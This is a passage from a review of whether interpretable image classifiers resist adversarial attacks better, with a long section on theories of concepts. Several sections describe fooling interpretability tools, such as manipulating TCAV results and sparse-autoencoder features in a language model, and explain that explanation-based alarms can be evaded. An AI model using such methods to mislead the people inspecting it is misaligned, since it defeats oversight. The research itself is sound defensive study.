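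Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, defend AmI in part. They generated 6,705 attacked pictures with Carlini's code. When they changed the setting that controls how much AmI strengthens the chosen neurons, it caught all the pictures that had got past it before. But these pictures had been made to pass the old setting, and Ma and colleagues did not attack the new one. They also don't report how many ordinary faces the new setting would wrongly reject. To match the detection rates in the original paper, they had to use a different value of the setting for almost every kind of attack, and a defender does not know which kind to expect.

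### Misleading the person who investigates

An attacker can also target the explanation itself. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) attacked TCAV, a method for measuring how much a concept matters to a class. To test whether stripes matter for zebras, a user supplies pictures of stripes and unrelated pictures. TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal features that separates the two groups, then measures whether moving a zebra picture's features in that direction raises the zebra score.

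Brown and Kvinge changed each pixel value in TCAV's example pictures of stripes by at most 8/255, so that the network's internal features for them resembled those for unrelated pictures. Stripes then appeared not to matter for recognising zebras in the TCAV results. In another test, they altered pictures of corgis so that their internal features resembled those for honeycombs, and corgis then seemed important for recognising honeycombs. The classifier had not changed in either test, so someone who trusted these results might remove a good feature or keep a bad one. The attack requires access to the example pictures, so investigators can protect themselves by collecting their own and keeping them secure.

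Other attacks alter the picture the user wants explained. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026), a small change to a photograph shifted the heat map explaining the output of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, towards the ground. CLIP still labelled the photograph "bench".

The features that sparse autoencoders find have a similar problem, which has been tested in most detail in language models. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed or added a single token (a word or part of a word) in a short text. In one model, this manipulated over 60% of the features they selected, and about 90% when the goal was to switch a feature off. The language model's own representation of the text seemed to change little, since probes for broad properties, such as whether a request was harmful,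 missed at most 4.5 percentage points more cases than on the original texts. Even replacing a word with a synonym changed about 30% of the most active features, although it never switched the selected features on or off. Li and colleagues do not see these results as a reason to reject sparse autoencoders, and hope that better methods will separate the reliable features from the rest.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders could filter out an attack on CLIP's image network. Passing the network's activations through them may have removed some of the adversarial noise, but the model still misclassified most of the attacked images.

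These attacks matter most when a running system uses explanations as an alarm, because an attacker controls the input. They are less of a threat when someone examines a classifier before release using trusted pictures. The synonym result is still a concern in that case, because it involved no attack.

### Bugs in code that people understand

Two AI safety researchers debated online how much protection fully understanding a neural network would give. One proposed that developers aim for mechanistic transparency, which means knowing a network's internal structure well enough to predict what it will do in untested situations. Developers could then detect a dangerous system before releasing it.

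The other researcher objected that this would cost too much. He estimated that training an image classifier cost about $50, while researchers had spent around ten person-years, or about $2.5 million, trying to understand one. The first researcher replied that later efforts would be cheaper because people would know what to look for.

The critic's more basic objection was that programmers presumably understand the code they write, and it still has bugs. Any description of a complicated system leaves out details, and the problem may be in one of them. The proponent replied that once developers can describe how part of the network should work, they can train that part to match the description more closely. If they train the parts separately, the remaining errors should be unrelated and make the system somewhat worse rather than cause a disaster. The critic doubted that this would work well,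 because he suspected that no description simple enough to be useful would be fully accurate.

The objection refutes the idea that understanding each part of a classifier guarantees that it has no faults. A programmer can know what every line of a program does without having worked out what the program will do with every input. Similarly, a unit's name may correctly describe how it responds to every ordinary photograph but not how it responds to altered ones.

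Understanding may still be useful for repairs, despite this objection. Programmers fix bugs by working out what the code does, and they would do much worse without that knowledge. The critic thought the research was worthwhile and doubted only that it would prevent disasters in the way the proponent described.

However, repairs help less against an attacker than they do in ordinary software. If a program has twenty bugs that users run into equally often, fixing nineteen prevents 95% of the failures. But if twenty weaknesses each let an attacker change the label of the same photograph, fixing nineteen does not improve robust accuracy on that photograph. The proponent's hope for unrelated errors has the same problem as the toy detectors, which a single change could still fool together despite their independent weights. Adversarial training has an advantage here because it works on weaknesses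 that nobody can describe.

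## Measured comparisons of interpretable and opaque classifiers

The weak claim is about robust accuracy, so researchers can test it by attacking an interpretable classifier and an opaque one and counting the errors. Several groups have done this with pictures of birds, digits and traffic signs, and one has done it with film music. Their results conflict, and few of the tests were fair to both classifiers.

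### What a fair comparison needs

The two classifiers in a comparison should differ only in what makes one of them interpretable. If the interpretable one also has a larger network or more training data, that could be the reason it is harder to fool. A good control is a classifier with the same design, including the bottleneck, trained without the concept labels.

The attack also has to suit each classifier. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) describes early experiments that got this wrong. The training loss had one term for wrong labels and another that penalised the network for reacting strongly to small changes, and the attack tried to increase the sum of the two. The penalty plays no part in choosing the label, so aiming the attack partly at raising it made the classifier look much more robust than it was.

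Adversarial training can make an opaque network much harder to fool, so a fair test needs adversarially trained baselines as well as ordinary ones. An interpretable classifier that beats only ordinary networks may still be a worse choice than an opaque one trained on attacks.

A comparison also can't show which classifier is more robust if both get everything right or both get everything wrong. Stable labels aren't enough either, because a useless classifier can produce them. At the most tolerant setting of the method Chen and Zhao use to correct wrong attributes, their classifier's output didn't depend on the image at all, and its accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack.

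### How robust opaque classifiers are

Researchers usually measure progress on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, where the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues has about 44% robust accuracy against AutoAttack. For TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, Khan and colleagues quote 84.9% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 56.6% under twenty steps of projected gradient descent. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached about 74% against AutoAttack by training a much larger network on both real and generated pictures.

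None of the comparisons below tests an interpretable classifier against one of the strongest opaque networks. Most use ordinary networks, smaller budgets or easier images.

### Bird photographs with altered pixels

Rasheed and colleagues, who proposed the filtering argument, met the requirement of a common network by training one design as a sequential bottleneck, as a joint bottleneck, and as an opaque classifier with no concept labels. For the bird images, they used Koh and colleagues' design, which is built on Inception V3, a standard image network. They then attacked all three classifiers with projected gradient descent.

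The opaque network was the most accurate on unaltered bird images and at budgets from 0.0005 to 0.001. Above that, the sequential bottleneck was the most accurate. At 0.005, it beat the opaque network by 10.7 percentage points and the joint bottleneck by 9. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that joint training lets fragile features reach the class head, which fits the evidence on leakage.

These budgets are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, so the opaque network's lead there matters little in practice. The bottleneck's lead comes at about 1.3/255, which an attacker could use but is only a sixth of the common limit.

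Adversarial training reversed the order. After all three models had trained on attacked bird images, the opaque network led the bottlenecks by about 9 points. It was also more robust to attack budgets it had not trained on, and to two other attacks that look for the smallest change that flips the label. Rasheed and colleagues think an opaque network adapts more easily because it can change any of its internal features, while a bottleneck is limited to its list of concepts. They still conclude that bottlenecks are inherently more robust, but their bird results support this only for networks without adversarial training.

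Rasheed and colleagues' digit experiments show smaller differences. At budgets above 0.1, the sequential bottleneck led the opaque network by 3.7 points, although one of its concepts was which digit the picture showed. After adversarial training, the opaque network did slightly better against projected gradient descent, and under other attacks the ranking depended on the attack and the budget. They also tried adding concepts such as closed loops and crossing lines. With up to three extra concepts, the joint bottleneck was about as easy to fool as the opaque network. With four, the joint bottleneck's accuracy under attack jumped above that of the sequential bottleneck, and with more it rose and fell without a clear trend.

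### Altering a picture before it exists

Zhang and colleagues suspected that earlier studies disagreed because they had altered different things. To alter each separately, they used an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. Partway through, their bird generator represents the picture by 15 named concepts. An experimenter can change the latent code slightly, or switch a concept from present to absent, and then let the generator finish the picture.

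One study compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a bottleneck model fitted on top of the same frozen network. It used only generated pictures that both models gave the same label, and treated that label as correct. Any later change of label counted as a failure.

The bottleneck did slightly worse than the opaque network under random changes. The smallest amount of noise in the latent code changed the opaque network's label on 27.1% of birds and the bottleneck's on 31.4%. Flipping one randomly chosen concept changed 42.7% of the opaque network's labels and 45.0% of the bottleneck's. The opaque network's labels changed less often at all nine strengths tested, but only one difference remained statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

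They also calculated how far a latent code can move with a guarantee that the label will not change. The method, randomized smoothing, adds noise with standard deviation σ to the code many times, classifies each resulting picture and takes a vote. If the top class gets a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up gets p₂, no change to the code shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the winner. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.13. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 votes per picture and cautious estimates of the shares. At σ = 0.1, the average radius on birds was 0.103 for the opaque network and 0.092 for the bottleneck. A similar calculation for flipped concepts guaranteed almost nothing for either model, since on nearly every bird it could not rule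 out that a single flip would change the vote.

The bottleneck had an advantage only when an attacker chose the change. Zhang and colleagues ran one of AutoAttack's attacks through the whole system, including the generator. The table shows how often each model's label stayed the same.

| What the attack changed | Budget | Opaque | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
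| Latent code | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The bottleneck classifier was harder to fool through the latent code but easier to fool through the concepts. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that a bottleneck filters out some changes but gives attackers a new way to attack. The second claim is doubtful, because the attack changed the generator's concepts, not the classifier's concept scores, and both classifiers received only the finished image. A simpler explanation is that a concept-based model responds more to changes in the concepts shown in an image.

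A classifier that changes its label after an attack may be right to do so. If the attack gives a black-winged bird white wings, the picture may now show a different species. Nobody checked what the altered birds looked like to a person.

On a second dataset, RIVAL-10, both models scored near the maximum. Its ten classes, such as trucks and frogs, are easy to tell apart. At σ = 0.1, both models kept every label and had the same average certified radius of 0.246, close to the maximum of about 0.25 possible with 1,000 votes. To make the task harder, Zhang and colleagues added ten classes that resembled the original ones. With the same moderate amount of latent noise, the ResNet-50 bottleneck then changed its label on 6.1% of pictures, compared with 8.0% for the opaque network. With DenseNet-161, another standard network, the bottleneck did worse, changing its label on about 10% of pictures,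 compared with 6.7% for the opaque network. The size of the concept list had no consistent effect either. When ten concepts flipped, the bottleneck was slightly more stable than the opaque network with 27 concepts and slightly less stable with 36.

Zhang and colleagues attacked latent values rather than pixels, so their results do not measure robust accuracy in the usual sense. A latent change of 0.03 has no fixed equivalent in pixel values. They also tested only generated images and only bottlenecks fitted to already trained networks, and they included no adversarially trained baseline.

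### Emotions in film music

The clearest advantage of a bottleneck over ordinary networks appears in a study of audio. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) examines networks that rate film music on eight qualities, such as sadness and tension. Its bottleneck model first predicts seven features that musicians can hear, including dissonance and how melodious the piece is, and then combines them in a linear layer. The paper compares this model with an ordinary opaque network and with a network that has the same bottleneck but was not trained on the seven features. It also tests adversarially trained versions of both opaque networks.

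The attack made tiny changes to the input to push the ratings as far as possible from the correct ones. Over ten training runs, it increased the error of both ordinary opaque networks much more than that of the interpretable model, which was about as robust as the adversarially trained networks. On unaltered music, the interpretable model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the true ones, similar to the adversarially trained networks (0.66 and 0.67) but lower than the ordinary ones (0.70 and 0.73).

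Hoedt and colleagues included a matched network and an adversarially trained baseline, but they did not match the training data. The opaque networks learned from 80% of a set of 360 excerpts. The interpretable model also learned from a collection of 5,000 excerpts that musicians had rated on the seven features. Training on more than ten times as much music could have made it more robust even if the features had meant nothing to people. A better control would have been an opaque network also trained on the larger collection, but on a task other than predicting the seven features.

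### Traffic signs and their attributes

Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi (2026), in *NeuroShield*, combined adversarial training with rules about traffic signs. Their network predicts a sign's class and, from the same internal features, its shape, colours and icon type. The class does not depend on the predicted attributes, so the network is not a bottleneck model. It more closely resembles the design Armstrong proposed, in which a network outputs attributes such as wings and fur alongside its label.

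Training penalises a confident label that the attributes don't support. In simplified form, the penalty is

−log( (product of the attribute probabilities) / (class probability) ),

or zero if the product is larger than the class probability. Suppose the network gives "stop sign" 0.9 and the expected shape, colour and icon 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The product is 0.36, which is 40% of 0.9, and the penalty is 0.92. The network pays this penalty on attacked pictures as well, so it has to get the attributes right under attack.

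At 8/255, the rules raised accuracy under attack by 18.1 points over adversarial training with the one-step attack, and by 17.35 points over adversarial training with projected gradient descent. Accuracy on unaltered signs did not fall. These gains are large, and adversarial training is the right kind of baseline, but this baseline looks weak because it added only about 10 points over ordinary training, far less than adversarial training usually adds on CIFAR-10. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues also reward the network for spreading its probability over all signs with the same attributes, which could make the loss harder for an attack to maximize without making the network harder to fool. AutoAttack would test this better than the two attacks they used.

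Chen and Zhao compared their method only with other concept-based models, so their results don't test the weak claim, but they do show how much the class head matters. The task was to add up five handwritten digits in a picture, and Chen and Zhao attacked one digit at a time with a budget of 0.11. The version that corrects wrong attributes kept more than 80% accuracy, while an otherwise identical version without the correction fell below 40%. Chen and Zhao had chosen the digit combinations so that any two classes differed in at least five attributes, which made wrong attributes easier to correct.

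Real traffic signs were harder because attacking a sign's colour also made the detectors get its shape wrong. The detectors had apparently learned to use one as a clue to the other. In the subset of signs used, for example, every diamond was white. There were then too many wrong attributes for the correction to handle, and its advantage faded as the attack budget grew. Adversarial training of the detectors reduced the spread of errors between attributes and restored the advantage.

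### Parts and prototypes

Zhang and colleagues also tested PixPNet, a classifier whose prototypes represent parts of an object. On generated images of birds, PixPNet changed its label more often than an ordinary ResNet in all four settings they report. With light noise in the latent code, for example, PixPNet changed its label 28.7% of the time and the ResNet 24.0%.

Part-based models did much better when people had labelled the parts. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmangkol and colleagues (2022) trained a network to mark which pixels belong to each part, such as an animal's head or legs. A very small second network then chose the class from this map. They adversarially trained both the part-based models and an opaque ResNet-50. On all three of their datasets, the part-based models were more accurate than the ResNet-50, with and without an attack. At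 equal robustness, their accuracy on unaltered pictures was up to 15 percentage points higher. This is the strongest result for the weak claim among these studies, but it required people to outline the parts in the training pictures.

Khan and colleagues instead started from a guarantee that comes with prototypes. Suppose a picture's internal features are at distance 3 from the nearest prototype of the right class and distance 5 from the nearest prototype of any other class. The features can then move by up to (5 − 3)/2 = 1 without changing the label. This guarantee extends to pixels only if the network never stretches a distance by more than some factor L. The picture can then safely move by up to 1/L, which is 0.25 if L = 4.

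A network that obeys such a limit is called Lipschitz. Khan and colleagues encouraged this by adding noise to each training picture and penalising the network if its features moved too far. The penalty doesn't enforce the limit, and at the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs still broke it on handwritten digits and 95% did on CIFAR-10. The robustness they report was therefore measured but not guaranteed.

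Their experiment separates the effect of prototypes from that of the penalty. They trained one network with the penalty and one without, froze both, and gave each three class heads, two opaque linear ones and one with prototypes. On the digits, the prototype head on the network trained with the penalty was the hardest to fool. It kept 53% accuracy at a budget of 0.20, where every model without the penalty was close to zero. Even without the penalty, the prototype head generally resisted attacks better than the two linear heads on the same network, on all three datasets.

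The results were less clear for colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, the combination was again the most robust against projected gradient descent. But under an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the model, the prototype model needed an average change of length 0.194 both with and without the limit. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten easy classes, an opaque head on the limited network was the most robust against projected gradient descent while accuracies were still substantial. The limit also reduced the prototype model's accuracy on unaltered Imagenette photographs from 76% to 67%.

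Khan and colleagues argue that a good classifier should change its answer only when the input has changed enough to change a person's. They think their digit model comes close, because it failed only where the digits had become hard to read. They accept that this isn't true for the colour photographs, because a person would usually still see the original object at the largest perturbation they tried.

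Even the claim about digits is doubtful. Khan and colleagues did not show the altered digits to people, and their model already got 47% of them wrong at a budget of 0.20. At that budget, white strokes (value 1) stay at 0.8 or above and the black background (value 0) stays at 0.2 or below, so most digits should remain easy to read. Goodfellow and colleagues found digits legible at 0.25. Khan and colleagues also did not compare their model with an adversarially trained one, such as the opaque digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept about 89% accuracy under projected gradient descent at a budget of 0.3.

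### Why the results disagree

The table lists the main comparisons. "Ordinary" means that the opaque network had no adversarial training.

| Study | Attack | Opaque baseline | Harder to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasheed and colleagues | Pixels of birds, 0.005 | Same network, ordinary | Bottleneck, by 10.7 points |
| Rasheed and colleagues | Pixels of birds | Same network, adversarially trained like the bottlenecks | Opaque, by about 9 points |
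| Zhang and colleagues | Latent code of birds, 0.03 | Same backbone, ordinary | Bottleneck, by 15.5 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Generator's concepts, 0.03 | Same backbone, ordinary | Opaque, by 3 points |
| Hoedt and colleagues | Film music | Same network, ordinary | Bottleneck |
| Hoedt and colleagues | Film music | Same network, adversarially trained | About equal |
| Chen and Zhao | One attribute at a time | None | Not tested |
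| Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues | Pixels of traffic signs, 8/255 | Adversarially trained | Network with rules, by 17 to 18 points |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | Pixels of photographs | ResNet-50, adversarially trained like the part-based models | Part-based |
| Khan and colleagues | Pixels of digits, 0.20 | Same networks with linear heads | Prototypes |
| Khan and colleagues | Pixels of Imagenette | Same networks with linear heads | Opaque |

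Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Bottleneck models are often more robust than ordinary networks, but almost any sensible constraint on training might have that effect. Compared with adversarially trained networks, the bottleneck model for music was only equally robust, and the ones for birds were less robust even though they had the same adversarial training.

The concept labels also differ in how much information they add to the class labels. The bird labels are the same for every picture of a species, so they show which species resemble each other but add nothing about an individual picture beyond its species. Outlines of an animal's head and legs do add information about the individual picture, as musicians' ratings do for a particular excerpt. This may explain why part-based models kept their advantage after adversarial training while bird bottlenecks lost theirs.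 The traffic-sign result doesn't fit this explanation, because those attributes also follow from the class. Either the rules help in some other way, or the gain would shrink against a better-trained baseline.

The remaining conflict between the two attacks in Zhang and colleagues' study depends on what should count as an error. Adding noise to a latent code or flipping a concept can change what the picture shows, so the original label may no longer be correct. Small changes to the pixels of a real photograph rarely put the correct label in doubt.

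A more decisive test would train the same bottleneck network with and without concept labels made for each picture, use the same adversarial training for both versions, and test them with AutoAttack at 8/255. Sitawarin and colleagues came closest, but their part-based models and their ResNet-50 differ in design as well as in labels, so their result can't show how much of the gain came from the human concepts.

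## What it takes to have the concept of a cat

In a bottleneck model, a concept is a score that a detector learns to produce from labelled pictures. Philosophers and psychologists usually mean something more demanding by the word. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) describes concepts as parts of conscious thoughts that people can recombine, so thinking "birds fly" uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying.

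What makes something a cat is a separate question from what someone needs in order to have the concept of a cat. The strong claim depends on the answers to both. To decide whether a person could have made a classifier's mistake, we need to know what counts as a mistake about cats and what people can base their judgments on.

### Definitions, typical cats and remembered cats

The oldest theory of concepts treats them as definitions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* explains that a definition gives conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for the concept to apply. The usual example is "bachelor", defined as an unmarried man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), much of the theory's appeal is that one list of conditions would explain how people learn a concept, how they sort things with it, and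 what it applies to.

It is hard to define a cat. The definition "a small, furry animal with four legs and whiskers" excludes hairless cats and cats that have lost a leg. Philosophers have had little success in defining other concepts either. Since Edmund Gettier challenged the traditional definition of knowledge in 1963, they have written dozens of papers on how to define it and still do not agree on a replacement.

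Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that the things a word covers may share only a family resemblance, with overlapping features but no single feature that all of them must have. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch tested a similar idea experimentally. People judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, for example, and are quicker to agree that an apple is a fruit. Prototype theorists explain this by saying that something falls under a concept if it has enough of the typical features.

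Suppose fur, whiskers and pointed ears are worth 2 points each, a short muzzle is worth 3 and a long tail is worth 1. Anything that scores at least 8 of the 10 points counts as a cat. A hairless cat scores 8 and passes. A fox has everything except the short muzzle, so it scores 7 and fails. The linear class head of a bottleneck model does this kind of sum. The weakness of such a sum is that a lifelike robot cat would score 10, more than the hairless cat.

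In exemplar theory, people compare a new animal with individual cats they remember, rather than with a summary of typical features. This makes it easier to explain how someone recognises both hairless and long-haired cats, since an average of the two would look like neither. Prototype-based classifiers partly work this way, despite their name, because their prototypes often come from patches of real training pictures. The robot would count as a cat on this theory too, because it looks like cats people remember.

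### A raccoon made to look like a skunk

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* reports a common complaint that prototypes make concepts superficial, because their features are mostly ones people can readily perceive. The psychologist Frank Keil tested whether children's concepts go deeper. According to JoVE, a publisher of scientific methods videos, Keil told children about a raccoon that was changed step by step until it was black with a white stripe and had implanted glands that made it smell like a skunk. He then asked whether it was a raccoon or a skunk. In another story, a tyre was made into a shoe.

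Children readily change their minds about what an object is after it has been altered, but they tend not to do so with animals. JoVE's version of the experiment has eight stories about animals and eight about objects, including one in which doctors saw the handle off a coffeepot and seal its spout. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most adults, and even children, say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog.

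These answers support the theory theory, the view that a concept is part of a theory. A child with this kind of concept has a rudimentary biology in which being a dog depends on something inside the animal. Such a biology also supports predictions. Asplin (1998), who told similar stories to seven-year-olds, ten-year-olds and adults, gives the example of the rule that animals have young of their own species. People can apply this rule to a newly discovered species, and Asplin argues that other theories of categorisation fail to explain how. Someone who applies it to Keil's raccoon will expect the animal to have raccoon young.

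The theory theory has trouble explaining how people share concepts. A vet and a four-year-old believe very different things about cats. If the concept of a cat depends on a person's whole theory of cats, the vet and the child have different concepts, and it is unclear how they can disagree about the same animal.

In *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, Laurence and Margolis (1999) suggest that a concept can have several kinds of structure attached to a simple core. People might use a prototype to recognise a cat at a glance and a theory to decide whether a surgically altered cat is still a cat. On this view, an image classifier imitates only the part of the concept that people use for quick recognition.

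### Robot cats

Keil's experiments show what people believe about altered animals, not whether those beliefs are correct. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke argued that being a cat does depend on more than appearance.

Putnam (1970) argued in *Is Semantics Possible?* that a word like "lemon" picks out a kind by its underlying nature, which scientists have to discover. A list of features such as yellow peel and a tart taste can't define the word, because a green lemon is still a lemon. Defining lemons as a kind whose normal members are yellow also fails, because the yellow fruit in the shops would still be lemons even if they turned out to be diseased and normal lemons were blue.

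Putnam imagined discovering that cats are robots controlled from Mars. People would still call them cats, and he thought they would be right. The linguist and philosopher Jerrold Katz replied that we should describe this discovery as "there are no cats". In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Putnam accepts that description for a different case, in which everyone had been hallucinating. If the familiar creatures are real but mechanical, he argues, the natural thing to say is that cats have turned out to be robots.

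In his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke agreed that cats could turn out not to be animals, and imagined discovering that they were demons. But he distinguished what people could discover from what could have been the case. Given that cats are in fact animals, a world with cat-shaped demons in their place would have contained no cats. An animal that looked like a cat but had the internal structure of a reptile would be a "fool's cat", as iron pyrites is fool's gold.

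Kripke reconciles the claim that cats must be animals with the claim that they could have turned out to be robots by arguing that people could have had exactly the same evidence while living among robots. *Could Cats Turn Out to Be Robots?*, a 1990 dissertation, examines the remaining puzzle of how cats might still turn out to be robots when we know that they are not.

Kripke's explanation of why cats must be animals is also incomplete. It relies on the idea of a rigid term, one that refers to the same thing in every possible situation. A University of Notre Dame handout, *Kripke's Naming and Necessity* (2011), objects that "cat" does not apply to the same things in every situation, because some contain no cats. The handout considers a weaker meaning of "rigid", under which anything that is a cat in one situation is a cat in all of them, but this doesn't rule out a cat that is not an animal.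 It then suggests a better explanation for terms such as "water", which is that people introduced the word for certain samples and it applies to anything of the same kind. The same could be true of "cat".

On both Putnam's and Kripke's accounts, a list of visible features doesn't determine whether something is a cat. A reptile could have every feature on the list and still not be a cat, while a real cat could lack them. Kripke imagines discovering that explorers had suffered from an optical illusion and that tigers have only three legs and no stripes, in which case the animals would still be tigers.

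Putnam thought that if animals on Mars looked just like tigers but had a silicon-based chemistry, whether to call them tigers would depend on the context. Some kinds have no single hidden structure. "Jade", for example, covers two chemically different minerals. If the members of a kind had only superficial features in common, those features would determine what belonged to it. Putnam thought that words for manufactured things, such as "pencil", usually work like "cat", although he admitted that defining them by a loose description is more plausible. A classifier that relies on appearance may therefore come closer to what makes something a truck than to what makes something a cat.

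### Sorting cats and understanding what they are

Some philosophers think concepts are abilities. On this view, having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Someone who could sort photographs of cats from all other photographs, but knew nothing else about cats, would have the first ability but not the second. They could not infer that a cat was once a kitten, or that a shaved cat is still a cat.

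Gareth Evans proposed a further requirement, the generality constraint, under which a concept must be available for use in other thoughts. Someone who can think that Tibbles is a cat and that Rex is asleep must also be able to think that Tibbles is asleep and that Rex is a cat. These new thoughts need not be true or even sensible. *The Generality of Particular Thought* argues that Evans's constraint is too strong but defends a weaker version.

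A bottleneck model meets part of this requirement. It can combine "fur" with "whiskers" or with "wings", including in combinations absent from its training data. But all its scores describe the picture it is processing, so it cannot represent that the cat next door had whiskers yesterday, or that a different animal might be a cat.

Christopher Peacocke used such requirements to tell concepts apart. He defined each concept by its possession condition, which is what someone must do to possess it. To have the concept "and", for example, a person must find it immediately compelling to infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold". For concepts tied closely to perception, such as "red", the condition may also require recognising examples. A condition for "cat" might require a person to judge that something is a cat when it looks like one in good light, and to withdraw that judgement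 on learning that, unlike other cats, it is a machine inside. An ordinary image classifier could meet only the first of these two requirements.

### Fodor's objection

Jerry Fodor, in *Having Concepts* (2004), denied that having a concept consists in being able to sort things or draw inferences. To have the concept of a dog, he wrote, is to be able to think about dogs "as such". If dogs are your grandmother's favourite animals, thinking about her favourite animals shows that you have the concept only if you think about them as dogs.

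One of Fodor's arguments concerns which inferences a person must accept to have the concept of a cat. If a person must accept all of them, no two people share the concept, since everyone has some unusual beliefs about cats. If only some are required, there has to be a principle for choosing them. The obvious one is to include inferences that hold because of the concept itself, such as from "bachelor" to "unmarried", and leave out those that depend on facts about the world. Fodor argued that nobody has explained what makes an inference belong to the first group. Putnam's robots show how hard this is, because people could discover that cats are not animals and go on thinking about cats, even though "cats are animals" seems an ideal candidate for that group.

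This argument is stronger against the claim that having the concept of a cat requires a fixed list of inferences than against the claim that it requires some understanding of cats. A person might need to accept many ordinary truths about cats, even if no particular one is required. Fodor would reply that this doesn't explain where the boundary lies between having the concept and lacking it. That is true, but many useful distinctions have vague boundaries.

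Fodor's own view, atomism, is that having one concept never requires having any other, as Stainton and Viger (2000) explain in a review of an earlier book of his. On this view, a person could have the concept of a cat without having the concepts of fur and whiskers. If Fodor is right, bottleneck models, which build "cat" out of such concepts, may resemble the way people recognise cats but not what it is to have the concept of a cat.

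On his view, having a concept is also separate from being robust. A person blind from birth can think about cats but cannot sort photographs of them, while a network might sort photographs perfectly without being able to think about anything. If he is right, a classifier's robust accuracy does not show whether it has the concept. We can test the strong claim without settling this dispute, because that claim is about which inputs a classifier gets wrong.

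### Two kinds of error

A classifier gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. If a cat and a lifelike robot produce identical photographs, no classifier can label both correctly, whatever concepts it uses, and neither can a person who has only the photographs. Adding concepts for other visible features, such as the shape of the pupils, doesn't help if the robot's makers have copied those features too.

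A classifier built on visible, human-interpretable concepts can therefore at best track what looks like a cat to people with ordinary eyesight and enough time to look at the picture. The philosopher Cameron Buckner notes in a 2020 article on adversarial examples that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog. Likewise, nobody who sees a cat-shaped cloud thinks there is an animal in the sky. The strong claim requires the classifier to track what looks as if it is a cat, so a classifier that labelled the cloud "cat" would be making an error that people do not make.

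Errors can then arise either because an object's appearance is misleading about what kind of thing it is, or because a detector misfires even though the appearance is clear.

| Picture | What a person would take it for | Classifier's label | Would a person share the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelike robot cat | Cat | "Cat" | Yes |
| Cat disguised as a skunk | Skunk | "Skunk" | Yes |
| Dog, with pixel values changed by up to 8/255 | Dog | "Cat" | No |
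| Static | Nothing in particular | "Lion" | No |

A picture of a dog at dusk that most people would mistake for a cat belongs in the same category as the robot. Under the strong claim, a classifier can get such pictures wrong but can't make the errors in the last two rows.

In a bottleneck model, the concept list often shows which kind of error has occurred. The robot's list accurately describes what anyone can see: it seems to have fur, whiskers and pointed ears. The mistake is concluding from these that it is a cat. The altered dog's list may include whiskers of the wrong length or a muzzle of the wrong shape, and a person comparing the list with the picture would disagree with it. Leakage is an exception, because it can change the label without changing any entry on the list. A rule that connects concepts to classes may catch the altered dog but not the robot, whose visible features all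 fit the label.

Robust accuracy hardly measures the errors that classifiers share with people. People often label test pictures by looking at them, so they would probably label a photograph of a lifelike robot cat as "cat", and the classifier would get credit for agreeing. Unlike the classifier, which has only the picture, a person could also pick up the robot, find the battery and correct themselves.

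### Patterns that people cannot see

The fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are invisible to people but help networks classify ordinary photographs. If these patterns carry real information about cats, a network that uses them is less obviously making a mistake. Buckner approaches this problem through a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed about scientific reasoning.

Goodman invented the word "grue". As Buckner puts it, something is grue if it is green before a certain time or blue after it. Suppose the time is midnight tonight. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first hypothesis predicts that emeralds will be green tomorrow and the second predicts that they will be blue. Goodman asked what justifies expecting green.

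Someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before midnight, green after) could define "green" as "grue before midnight and bleen afterwards". That person could find "green" suspicious because its definition mentions a time, just as we might find "grue" suspicious. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because they have long used it successfully, which might be a historical accident.

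A similar problem arises when a network learns from photographs. Suppose every cat in the training set has a faint texture that no dog has. The network could then predict the labels equally well by checking whether the animal looks like a cat or by checking for the texture, and nothing in the data favors either rule. An attacker can later add the texture to a photograph of a dog, and the two rules will give different labels for the first time.

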